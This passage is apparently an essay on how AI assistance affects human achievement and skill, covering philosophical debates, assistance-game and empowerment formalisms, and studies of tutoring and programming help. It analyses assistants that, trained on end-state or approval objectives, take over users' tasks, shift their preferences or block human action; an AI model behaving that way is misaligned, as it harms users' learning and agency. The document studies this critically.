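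A bakery owner asks an AI for a program to keep track of her stock. She explains what she needs, tests the program, finds that it counts returned loaves as sold, and asks the AI to fix it. Here she is directing the work, and much of the program's design comes from her. But when the AI tells her which file to open and what to paste into it, she is following instructions, and when she restarts the AI after it gets stuck, she is maintaining it. She may do all three in one afternoon. If she only wants to know how many loaves to bake, she may not care how much of the program is her own work.

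If a man types "a harbour at dusk" into an image generator and the first image happens to be beautiful, he is lucky, rather like a lottery winner. If he has a particular light in mind, rejects 199 images and changes his description each time, the result depends much more on his judgement. The extra time alone doesn't make the result more his own, because pressing the button two hundred times without looking would also take time but wouldn't involve his judgement.

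In each example, we can estimate the person's contribution by asking which features of the result would have been different if they had chosen differently. This is close to the test for the money case, except that it applies to one feature at a time. A single percentage would be misleading because contributions to different features have no common scale. The student with two pages of notes, for example, may have contributed nearly all of the argument and almost none of the prose.

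### Is there an achievement gap?

Danaher and Nyholm think automation tends to make people's tasks less valuable and less demanding, and to weaken the causal link between workers and results. They call this loss an *achievement gap* and present it as the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which a machine does something bad and nobody seems to be the right person to blame.

*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) reports an objection from the philosopher Tigard, who argues that having nobody to blame and having nobody to praise are problems with different structures. The comparison does seem strained. After a crash involving a driverless car, the victims want somebody to answer for the harm, and there may be no suitable person. But if robots build a car without human help, there may be no human achievement to praise anybody for. Tigard still accepts that workers may miss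 chances to achieve something, so his objection doesn't remove the practical worry.

Scripter's more serious complaint is that Danaher and Nyholm haven't shown that automation will leave fewer chances overall to achieve things at work. He agrees that it will remove some, but thinks the total also depends on how many new ones it creates.

Scripter's main example is doctors. If AI takes over diagnosis, specialists lose the chance to use a skill that took years to learn. But doctors with less training, perhaps in remote areas, can then cure patients they would otherwise have lost. Scripter calls this *achievement spread*. Doctors may also have more time for surgery or for explaining treatments, which he calls an *achievement swap*. An economist told him that, similarly, when software took over long calculations in economics, researchers spent the time building better statistical models. Scripter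 thinks bank tellers also gained when cash machines freed them to give advice.

Scripter considers a case that seems to count against his view, a device that lets anyone cure any disease by touch. Its users would save countless lives, but healing would be so easy that it might no longer be an achievement. He replies that diagnosis is only one part of a doctor's work and the rest remains hard. He expects achievement to spread when the automated task serves a larger aim, when it belongs to a job with other challenging parts, and when one person's success doesn't reduce another's. His reply is reasonable as long as the other parts remain hard. If AI also chooses the treatment and performs the operation, the doctor becomes more like a user of the device.

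By these conditions, the novelist loses little if an assistant checks her dates, but writing the last eleven chapters is a large part of what she set out to do. Even if AI helped thousands of other people write their first novels, that wouldn't give her back the chance to finish hers herself.

Scripter also thinks Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe the warehouse. Choosing a route past the shelves was never much of an achievement, and collecting goods at high speed for a whole shift is still difficult. In his view, workers mainly lose control over their own movements, while scanners let managers watch how fast they work. He calls this an *autonomy gap*. The label affects the remedy, because managers who believe that workers lack a sense of achievement may respond with prizes and competitions and leave the surveillance in place. A writer can also achieve something while having little control over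 it, for example by working extremely hard for months on a book while obeying an AI assistant's instructions.

### Shared credit and the machine's own achievement

Perhaps these judgements are too individualistic. Danaher and Nyholm point out that teams produced many of history's great achievements, and ask whether people who work with machines could see themselves as part of a team. They suspect this idea would not convince workers in marginal roles, who would need to feel that their tasks were essential to the joint result. The bakery owner could meet that standard, since nobody else knew how her shop handled returned loaves. Any classmate could have pasted in the title as well as the student did, so her part was not essential. She might still feel proud of the essay, as a football fan feels proud when their team wins, but her pride wouldn't show that she had contributed.

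If the person didn't achieve the result, maybe the AI did. In *Artificial achievements* (2023), Kieval argues that AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol has the essential features of an achievement under Bradford's theory, and that the achievement belongs to the program. Since Bradford traces the value of achievements to human capacities, a program's achievement might have no value in itself.

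Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, doubts that AlphaGo achieved anything. Learning Go wasn't difficult for it in any obvious sense, since such a program can play millions of games in the time a person takes to play tens or hundreds. It also isn't clear that AlphaGo had the beliefs that Bradford requires for competence, or that it acted for reasons. Karlan doesn't rule out that a future machine could achieve something.

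Whoever is right, how much credit a person deserves for work done with an assistant depends on what that person did. If the assistant achieved the essay, then the student who pasted in the title didn't. If nobody achieved it, she doesn't get the credit just because she was the only human involved.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee Sedol had won eighteen world titles when AlphaGo beat him four games to one. He retired in November 2019 and said that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan notes that politics within Korean Go may also have played a part, so we can't be sure that he retired because of AlphaGo, but many people found Lee's stated reason convincing.

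AlphaGo was Lee's opponent in five games and made none of his moves, so it did not preempt him the way an assistant preempts the novelist. When he played human opponents afterwards, he still had to find every move himself, and the result still depended on the moves he found. If he lost anything, it was the chance to be the best player, human or machine.

Karlan thinks the chance to be the best Go player was worth fairly little. If the only Go players in the universe were five bad ones, being the best of them would hardly be worth anything. If two superb players met repeatedly and one always won narrowly, nearly all the value would lie in the games rather than in the ranking. A fighter jet is faster than Usain Bolt, but this takes nothing away from being the fastest human sprinter.

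One might reply that people never expected to outrun machines, but had thought of reasoning as their own. Karlan answers that perfectionists value capacities that are characteristic of human beings, whether or not they are unique to us. If we discovered aliens who could reason as we do, reasoning well would be no less worthwhile for us. This reply is persuasive about the value of playing Go, but it doesn't show that Lee was wrong to stop. If being the best was what made years of effort worthwhile to him, he could have agreed with Karlan and still have lost his reason to continue. Dunkle's theory, which measures achievements against the competition, also needs to exclude machines from the comparison. Otherwise a program that plays without effort could make a human champion's victories worth less.

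Karlan also considers the fear that AI will make achievements too easy, and he offers chess as evidence against it. Programs have beaten the best humans for more than twenty years, yet people still compete for large prizes, and by 2020 more people were registering to play online than ever. Players have learned new openings from the programs and taken up faster forms of the game. He expects people who train with AI to go on to harder achievements, provided they aren't already near the limit of human ability. A chess program can therefore outclass a grandmaster and also help her train. It would preempt her only if it supplied her moves during a game, which the rules of chess forbid.

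Karlan is more worried about *displacement*, in which AI takes over an activity and people stop doing it. The program AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, which used to require skilled biologists. People can still learn that skill, and he thinks it may be as worthwhile as ever. But universities pay these experts because they need the structures, and are unlikely to fund the skill as a hobby. If neural networks eventually make all the important discoveries in a field, its scientists may be left maintaining the networks.

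Discovery is also more vulnerable to AI than Go is, because only one discoverer can be first. A student can still work out a centuries-old theorem for herself, as long as nobody shows her the proof. But if a machine proves an open conjecture, every mathematician who hoped to prove it first loses the chance, including those who never asked for help.

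## Why an assistant rewarded for results takes over the task

Unlike those mathematicians, the student and the novelist did ask for help, and an assistant could have given them a hint. But there is a general argument that training pushes an assistant towards supplying the finished proof and the finished chapters:

1. Some outcomes get part of their value from the person's own effort.
2. Developers train an assistant on an objective that scores only the end state, or the person's approval at that moment.
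3. A capable assistant scores most reliably on such an objective by doing the task itself.
4. If the assistant does the task itself, the person's effort is no longer part of the outcome.
5. So a capable assistant trained in this way tends to destroy some of the value of those outcomes.

The argument only needs some results to be worth having because of the effort they took. Anyone who thinks people simply overrate effort will reject this starting point, but games are a fairly clear example. In *What Can I Do for You* (2026), a study of AI companions in virtual reality games, letting the companion play made the game less demanding, but players' scores for challenge, mastery and meaning dropped sharply. Players were still glad to hand over chores, such as the repetitive daily tasks in *Genshin Impact*.

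### Scoring the end and scoring the route

An *end-state objective* scores only the situation reached, while a *history-sensitive objective* also scores how it came about, including who did what. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar distinction in the discussion of his post *consequentialism and corrigibility*. An agent with preferences about future states chooses between courses of action by comparing the world after each is over. Other kinds of preference can also depend on what happens along the way.

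In his 2008 essay *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky argues that people should value some things as processes. He imagines a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games to avoid boredom. The games contain difficult tasks, so people use other programs that take over when they get stuck. One programmer then makes the game harder and another makes it easier, when it would be simpler to sell a screen saying the player has won. Yudkowsky concludes that a lasting source of meaning has to be good to pursue as well as good to have. He describes this as valuing 4D states, which extend through time, and not only 3D states, the world at a single moment.

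He makes an exception for problems such as cancer, where the result matters far more than the search. But in a race, he thinks it matters that runners use their own skill and willpower instead of just pressing a button to win.

A reader of the essay doubted that the distinction means much, because memories are physical and so are part of the present state of the world. A novelist who wrote her book remembers writing it, and an objective that scores only the end state could give credit for that memory. But a powerful enough machine could give her a false memory along with the chapters. Anyone who thinks the false memory is worth less needs to know whether she really wrote the book, which is a fact about the past.

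A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a different problem: preferences over whole histories can encode anything. An objective that gave an assistant a point for every hour a user spent stuck would take history into account, but it would be terrible. So we also need to specify which parts of the history should count.

An objective can account for some of the losses without being history-sensitive. The student wants to be able to find proofs, and her later performance will show whether she can. An objective that included her exam results would reflect the harm done by giving her a ready-made proof, and developers could in principle use reinforcement learning to train a tutor on it. Measuring later results doesn't help the novelist in the same way, because there will still be a good book with her name on it, and the book won't show who wrote the last eleven chapters.

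### Wanting to do it yourself is also a preference

The most serious objection to the argument is that an assistant giving people what they really wanted would already leave them the effort they value. The novelist wants to write her own ending, so an assistant that writes it for her has misunderstood her. In *If We Succeed*, computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) says machines should pursue our objectives, meaning our preferences about complete futures. A complete future includes who wrote the ending, so the novelist's wish to write it herself would count among those preferences.

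This objection is right about an ideal assistant. It shows that the trouble comes from the measures developers use in place of people's full preferences, rather than from help itself. The argument then depends on whether those measures capture a person's wish to do something herself.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, expected the objection and don't think it is enough. They want advanced AI systems to treat people's control over their own goals as a separate and primary objective, mainly because AI can change what people want. A system that scores well by satisfying preferences could also score well by making them easier to satisfy, for instance by persuading the novelist that finishing the book herself doesn't matter. In their simulations, AI systems changed people's values drastically even with only a tenth or a hundredth as much influence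 as other forces.

Mitelut and colleagues are writing about superhuman systems, and a separate objective would be awkward in an ordinary chat assistant. An assistant that put people's control over their own goals ahead of everything else might give the man with the leaking pipe a plumbing lesson. But they are right that "give people what they want" is incomplete if the assistant can influence what people want. Russell raises the same problem when he asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

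Russell is also unsure that people would build an assistant that respected their wish to make an effort. He imagines machines that agree people should exert themselves and offer to stand back. But exertion is tiring and people are often short-sighted, so they may design the machines to help slightly more than the machines would choose to. He calls this slope toward more help "very slippery indeed".

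Some evidence suggests that approval ratings push in this direction. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting users' beliefs, making value judgements for them or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their values. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

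Some users in the study asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and sent them. A few regretted it at once and told Claude things like "it wasn't me". Interactions with signs of this kind of harm got fewer thumbs-ups than average, so ratings can reflect a loss once the user has noticed it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model of the kind that developers use to score answers during training. They used 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the model choose among them. The share of disempowering choices changed little when the model had more answers to choose from, so its scores neither strongly favored such answers nor corrected for them.

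These results are only partly about effort. Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They also can't tell how users would have rated a different answer to the same request. Still, the ratings give little reason to expect that approval alone would teach an assistant not to take over a task.

### The assistance game

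We can state the point about preferences more exactly with an *assistance game*, a formal model in which a human and an assistant share one reward that only the human knows at the start. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it, the game has:

- a set of states *s* that the world can be in
- a set of actions *h* for the human and a set of actions *a* for the assistant
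- a set of reward parameters θ, which describe what the human might want
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a shared reward R(*s*, *h*, *a*; θ)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can give later rewards less weight

At every step, the human and the assistant each choose an action and receive the same reward. The human knows θ. The assistant can use everything that has happened so far, but it has to infer θ from what the human does. If R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second and so on, their joint aim is to maximise the expected value of

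R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The reward in an assistance game can depend on the human's action *h*, so it can easily give the human credit for doing something themselves. For a crossword, the reward R could be 1 when the human fills in a correct answer and 0 when the assistant does. An assistant that maximised this reward would never fill in an answer before the human could, but it might explain how cryptic clues work.

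A reward of this kind is called *Markov* because it depends only on the current state and actions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that no Markov reward can capture some preferences about histories. Suppose a student has two similar exercises and wants the assistant to solve either one as a worked example and leave her the other. Suppose also that the state records only which exercises are finished.

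Let the reward on the first exercise be *w* if the assistant solves it and *x* if the student does. On the second, let it be *y* if the assistant solves it and *z* if the student does. The two histories she wants, in which each of them solves one exercise, score *w* + *z* and *x* + *y*. The two she doesn't want, in which one of them solves both, score *w* + *y* and *x* + *z*. Each pair adds up to *w* + *x* + *y* + *z*, so the two histories she wants can't both score higher than the two she doesn't. This is still true if the reward on the second exercise is discounted.

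We can fix this by having the state record who solved the first exercise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that Abel and colleagues' result concerns rewards defined on the original problem's states. But a designer has to know what to record. Abel and colleagues doubt that learning a reward that could depend on the whole history is practical, because the difficulty grows so quickly with the history's length.

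### Why the rewards in use leave effort out

Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistance games in the building game Minecraft, where the goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ arrangements of blocks. The human had a plan of a house that the assistant could not see. A correct change to a block earned one point and an incorrect change lost one, whoever made it.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant, AssistanceZero, with a computer model of a human builder. Working alone, the model completed 90 per cent of a house on average and placed or broke blocks 245 times. With AssistanceZero, it completed about 93 per cent with 179 such actions, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues treat this fall in human actions as a success. Real people also needed fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an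 expert human helper and 1.7 for a system trained to imitate one.

These are good results for players who only want a finished house, but many people play Minecraft because they enjoy building, and doing a quarter less of it isn't obviously an improvement for them. The game tracks who places each block, so the researchers could have given a higher reward for the human's blocks. They had no particular reason to, because they drew the goals from a collection of houses, and a house plan doesn't show whether the player wants to build it themselves.

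Recording who did what is harder in a conversation. A student may get the key idea for a proof from her own notes, from something the assistant mentioned in passing, or from both. Checking the result is much easier. To train language models with assistance games, Laidlaw and colleagues propose having another model judge whether the task was complete by the end of the conversation. For programming, they suggest running hidden tests on the code, which also wouldn't measure who wrote it.

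A model that judges whole conversations could do better if the task description said something like "help me find this proof without telling me the key step". But someone would have to write such wishes into the training tasks, and real users often leave them out of their requests.

A reward that takes account of who does the work can still favour the assistant over the human. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding another version of the assistant only for its own actions, to give it a clearer signal to learn from. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting.

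### A worked example

Suppose someone is working on a problem, and the assistant can solve it, give a hint or stay out of it. A solution is worth 10 points to the person, and each unit of effort they spend subtracts 1 point. They may also value having solved it themselves, with or without a hint, which we can represent as a bonus of 20 points.

| | Solve | Hint | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
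| Person's effort | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Score without a bonus | 10 | 5 | −2 |
| Score with a bonus of 20 | 10 | 21 | 6 |
| Score with 5 points per unit of effort instead | 10 | 20 | 28 |

Without the bonus, a hint scores 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5, so the assistant should solve the problem. Better hints wouldn't change this, because even a hint that always worked would score 10 minus the effort it left to the person, which is still less than solving would score.

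With the bonus, a hint scores 0.8 × 30 − 3 = 21 and becomes the best choice. If the bonus is *B*, hinting beats solving when 0.8 × (10 + *B*) − 3 is more than 10, so *B* must be more than 6.25. Hinting can therefore be the better choice even when the effort is worth less than the solution, which is worth 10.

This result also depends on what counts as the person's own work. Suppose the person would value the solution more only if they found it without any help. Hinting then scores 5 again and staying out scores 6, so the assistant should solve the problem after all. The person is so likely to fail alone that the assistant should stay out only if the bonus is more than 30.

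The assistant may not know whether the person cares about doing it themselves. If the chance that they do is *q*, the expected bonus is 20*q*, so the assistant should hint when *q* is more than 0.3125. If *q* is 0.3, hinting scores 9.8 on average, slightly less than the 10 for solving. But if the assistant could ask and get a reliable answer, it would hint to the people who wanted the bonus and solve the problem for the rest, scoring 0.3 × 21 + 0.7 × 10 = 13.3 on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the interruption lowers the score by less than 3.3 points. An assistant trained on successful solutions alone would have no reason to ask, because the answer couldn't affect its score.

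Rewarding effort directly can lead the assistant to withhold useful help. Suppose we drop the bonus and give the assistant 5 points for each unit of effort the person makes, whether or not they succeed. Hinting then scores 5 + 15 = 20, and staying out scores −2 + 30 = 28. The assistant now stays out because the person works harder without a hint, even though they will fail six times out of ten.

We could reward effort only when the person succeeds. Hinting would then score 17, and both solving and staying out would score 10. But the assistant could score higher by giving a confusing hint. If the confusion doubled the effort to 6 units and left the chance of success at 0.8, the score would rise to 26. The bonus for reaching the solution avoids this problem, because the same confusing hint would score 0.8 × 30 − 6 = 18, less than the 21 for a clear one. This fits Danaher and Nyholm's view that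 arbitrary burdens don't add to an achievement.

### Is doing the task the surest way to score?

Unlike the assistant in the example, an assistant often doesn't know what a solution looks like, and then doing the whole task may be a poor way to get a good result. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, describe programmers who accept a large block of suggested code and then have to spend time fixing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. The researchers trained an assistant to suggest less and compared it with a strong alternative in a study with 18 people. Participants preferred the new assistant 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and they accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often.

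So an assistant can sometimes score better by leaving decisions to the person, even on an ordinary measure of success. But this protects people's effort only while the assistant is unsure what they want. If it learned exactly what kind of ending the novelist wanted, it would no longer have this reason to let her write the ending herself.

Robots that help people with physical tasks raise a similar issue. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people worked with a robot at varying levels of automation. As the robot did more of the work, performance generally improved, but people felt less in control. They could keep their sense of control and still perform nearly as well as possible, which suggests that leaving people a real part in the task may reduce performance only slightly. But a designer whose only objective is speed has no reason to accept even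 a small slowdown.

One could also reply that people will make what Scripter calls an achievement swap, and in *High Challenge* Yudkowsky himself suggests clearing away low-quality work to make room for high-quality work. This reply is weaker when the assistant can also do the high-quality work, because the same objective then gives it a reason to take over that work too.

### Giving people more control

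Some researchers try to avoid guessing what people want by training assistants to increase what people are able to do. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's own actions can influence what happens next. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) imagine someone trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end or move the objects so the person can walk.

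To calculate empowerment, we start with a person in some state and look a fixed number of steps ahead. Let A be the sequence of actions they take and S the state they end up in. First we measure how uncertain S is if we don't know what they will do. This uncertainty is called entropy and written H(S). Then we measure how uncertain S still is once we know their actions, which is H(S | A). The difference is the *mutual information* between the actions and the final state:

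I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow is high when different actions reliably lead to different states, because knowing the actions then removes a lot of uncertainty about the state. It is zero if the same thing happens whatever the person does. Empowerment is the highest value of this mutual information across all the ways the person might choose their actions. When the outcome of each action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can reach 8 squares of a grid has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If a robot moves a block so that the person can reach 16 squares, their empowerment rises to 4 bits.

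Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the assistant's ordinary reward. In one test, four blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. An assistant that treated every square as a possible goal and tried to infer the right one succeeded only half the time, and sometimes put a block on the goal. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.3 in the other assistant's successful runs. Inferring the goal worked best when there were only two candidates and one of them was right.

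*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a related measure, *effective empowerment*, which is based on what people tend to do rather than on the most control they could have. It is the mutual information between a person's current action and the state at a randomly chosen later time, summed over the whole interaction with less weight on later steps. Under certain assumptions, including that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well people do on average by their own standards. That assumption is unlikely to hold for most real goals.

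Ellis and colleagues apply the idea to language models. When the next few lines of a program are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. The researchers therefore used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was in programs that people had written. They trained their assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a chosen threshold and then stop, so that the programmer could make the next real decision.

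Empowerment protects the influence of a person's actions on the outcome, which an end-state objective can miss. In Yudkowsky's money example, the mutual information between your work and your total is zero under the top-up but not under the flat gift, because only the gift leaves your total dependent on your work. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) likewise points out that a state can remain reachable even when a person's own actions have little effect on whether they reach it.

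However, Yang and colleagues found that empowering one person can leave another less empowered. They trained assistants to help a user in simulated grids that also contained a bystander. In 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant. A manager's scheduling assistant might have a similar effect if it kept reserving the best meeting rooms before anyone else could.

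Empowerment measures what someone can do, not what they have done, so it misses achievement even for the person being helped. The novelist may still be able to write a thousand different endings on the day she gives up. Writing one rules out the others, so finishing the book doesn't raise her score on a measure of open possibilities.

A machine could also give her a lot of empowerment without leaving her anything to write. Suppose it offers 1,024 complete novels and produces whichever one she selects with a single keystroke. Choosing among 1,024 outcomes gives her 10 bits of empowerment. She has full control over which book she gets, but she has done none of the work that mattered to her. The empowering robot in the hallway example leaves the person to walk only because the example doesn't include a machine that carries people wherever they ask.

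Ellis and colleagues designed their method for programmers, and it has a related weakness as a tutor. It takes over whatever a language model can easily predict. That may include a standard homework proof, because the proof appears in many textbooks the model was trained on. But the student still has to work hard to find the proof, and that work can be the whole point of the exercise.

### When help feels more useful than it is

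User ratings don't reliably correct for these problems because people often can't tell which help is good for them. Researchers at Stanford AI Lab describe an experiment in which people answered college chemistry questions with help from language models. The models that people called helpful didn't always lead to the most correct answers. The researchers put this down to misplaced trust in confident wording. One participant preferred to do some of the work and said the task might be less fun if the AI gave all the answers.

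In another of the lab's experiments, people learned to park a simulated car. Personalised AI training encouraged them to practise reversing, which they found uncomfortable and frustrating. They rated this training less helpful than the alternative, but it led to better parking. A developer who chose between the two programmes by learners' ratings would have picked the worse one.

*Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compared a general-purpose AI with TestCompass, a tool that guides students but leaves them to write their own software tests. Students rated the general-purpose AI more helpful, but their tests didn't cover significantly more of the requirements. The experiment lasted one session, so it doesn't establish that TestCompass taught them more.

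A person's success with an assistant can be a poor guide to their own ability. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people with AI help finished a round of a board game holding 27 of 64 discs on average, while people without it held 22. The assisted players also rated their own performance more highly. But they showed no reliable advantage in rounds without the assistant, and those who did better with help tended to do worse without it. This doesn't prove that the help made them worse, because weaker players may have relied on it more.

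People don't always prefer the assistant that leaves them less to do. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) tested an assistant that, during a time-critical task, sometimes left people to work out exactly what its alerts referred to. People's ratings of its helpfulness held steady over the session, while their ratings of the comparison assistant declined. They also found the task no more demanding or frustrating, although the researchers had expected the extra work to feel like a burden. One participant enjoyed giving answers because it felt like accomplishing something on their own, but people didn't welcome every form of participation.

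## Tutoring: what ready answers do to learning

The mathematics student who wants to get better at proofs needs effort mainly because it builds skill. If an assistant spares her the effort and she learns less, the loss should show up in her *unassisted performance*, meaning how well she does without the AI afterward. Researchers have measured this in schools, universities and online experiments since 2023, and have found both losses and gains.

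### Why practice scores mislead

People build a skill by recalling what they know, trying to use it and correcting their mistakes. Recalling a method makes it easier to recall next time. An attempt shows the learner which step she can't do, and a correction is most useful just after she has got that step wrong. A student who reads a finished proof may follow every line without ever having to decide what the next line should be, which she will have to do in the exam.

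How well students do during practice can be a poor guide to how much they learn. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later the students who had reread it recalled more than the others, but a week later they recalled less.

Practice scores are even less informative when an AI assistant helps, because they measure the person and the assistant together. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available, then alone again. Their scores with the AI systematically overestimated how well they later did alone.

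### Fifty classes in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports the best-known classroom trial. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

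The researchers varied only the resources classes had during practice. Some classes had their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had safeguards. Both ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions for both. GPT Base was given the problem and told to tutor the student and follow her instructions carefully. GPT Tutor was also given the correct solution, common mistakes, and teachers' advice on responding to them. It was told to ask for the student's own work before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution.

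In the practice period, students with only books scored 28 out of 100 on average. Students with GPT Base scored 42 (48 per cent higher), and students with GPT Tutor scored about 64 (127 per cent higher). In the exam, students who had practised with only books scored 32. Those who had used GPT Base scored 27 (17 per cent lower), and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the students with only books.

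The safeguards prevented the harm but didn't produce any measurable learning. Students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores and then did no better than students who had never had a laptop, though they thought they had. The GPT Base students didn't notice that they had done worse.

The students who used GPT Base might have done badly in the exam because they had learned mistakes. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. It therefore differed from GPT Tutor in two ways, since it gave solutions away and many of them were wrong.

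Bastani and colleagues think copying is the better explanation. Students did worse on practice problems where GPT Base often made logical errors, but they didn't do significantly worse on the matching exam problems. GPT Base's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, although students who were reading the solutions should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. Most of the students' messages to GPT Base just asked for the answer.

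This evidence is good but not conclusive. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss on problems that GPT Base always got right was about 3.5 points, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no loss. Models have become much better at school mathematics since 2023, so a student who copies today will usually copy something correct. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, also points out that they tested a single tool "with fairly simple prompt engineering" (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

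### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. For the fraction experiments, they gave GPT-5 every solution in advance to avoid wrong answers. People in the AI group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

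People could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of low *persistence*, the willingness to keep working on a hard task. The table shows what people did on the last three problems.

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
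| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the top row is partly due to who remained in the analysis. The researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, because those people might not know how to do fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still meet this cutoff by copying the AI's answers. The researchers excluded 26 per cent of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it, so the AI group probably kept more of its weakest members.

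They fixed this in the repeat by screening people on three easy problems before the AI appeared, and excluded about 12 per cent of each group. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The smaller gap is the better single figure for fractions. The reading experiment also screened people beforehand, though with only one question, and both differences were significant.

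Part of the gap arose because the AI group skipped more problems, and skipped problems counted as unsolved. But the AI group also did worse on the problems it attempted. In the repeated fractions experiment, it got about 79 per cent of these right, compared with 83 per cent for the other group. In reading, it got about 83 per cent right, compared with 90 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also asked people in the repeated experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61 per cent who said they mainly took answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. The 27 per cent who said they mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, close to the results for people who never had AI.

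People chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. The remaining 12 per cent said they hadn't used the AI at all. Their practice was therefore much like that of the group without it, yet they solved 89 per cent of the final problems, against that group's 77. The difference probably reflects what kind of people they were. Such differences may also explain some of the poor showing by people who took answers, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start.

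Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After a run of instant answers, ordinary work may feel slower than it should. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do alone. The experiments didn't test either explanation, and some people may just have been annoyed at losing the tool. In the repeat experiment, the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but theirs contained only three worked examples they had already seen.

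### Programmers learning something new

People paid a few dollars to practise fractions online may not care whether they learn anything. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people doing tasks closer to their own work. They gave 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

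The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the AI. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The biggest difference came on quiz questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, so they had practised this skill.

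Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four people had it write all their code, finished in under 20 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, nearly as much as people without AI. Four others kept asking the AI to check or repair their code. They were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest score, at 24 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they suggest that people can exchange many messages with an assistant and still learn little.

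### Knowing that one could ask

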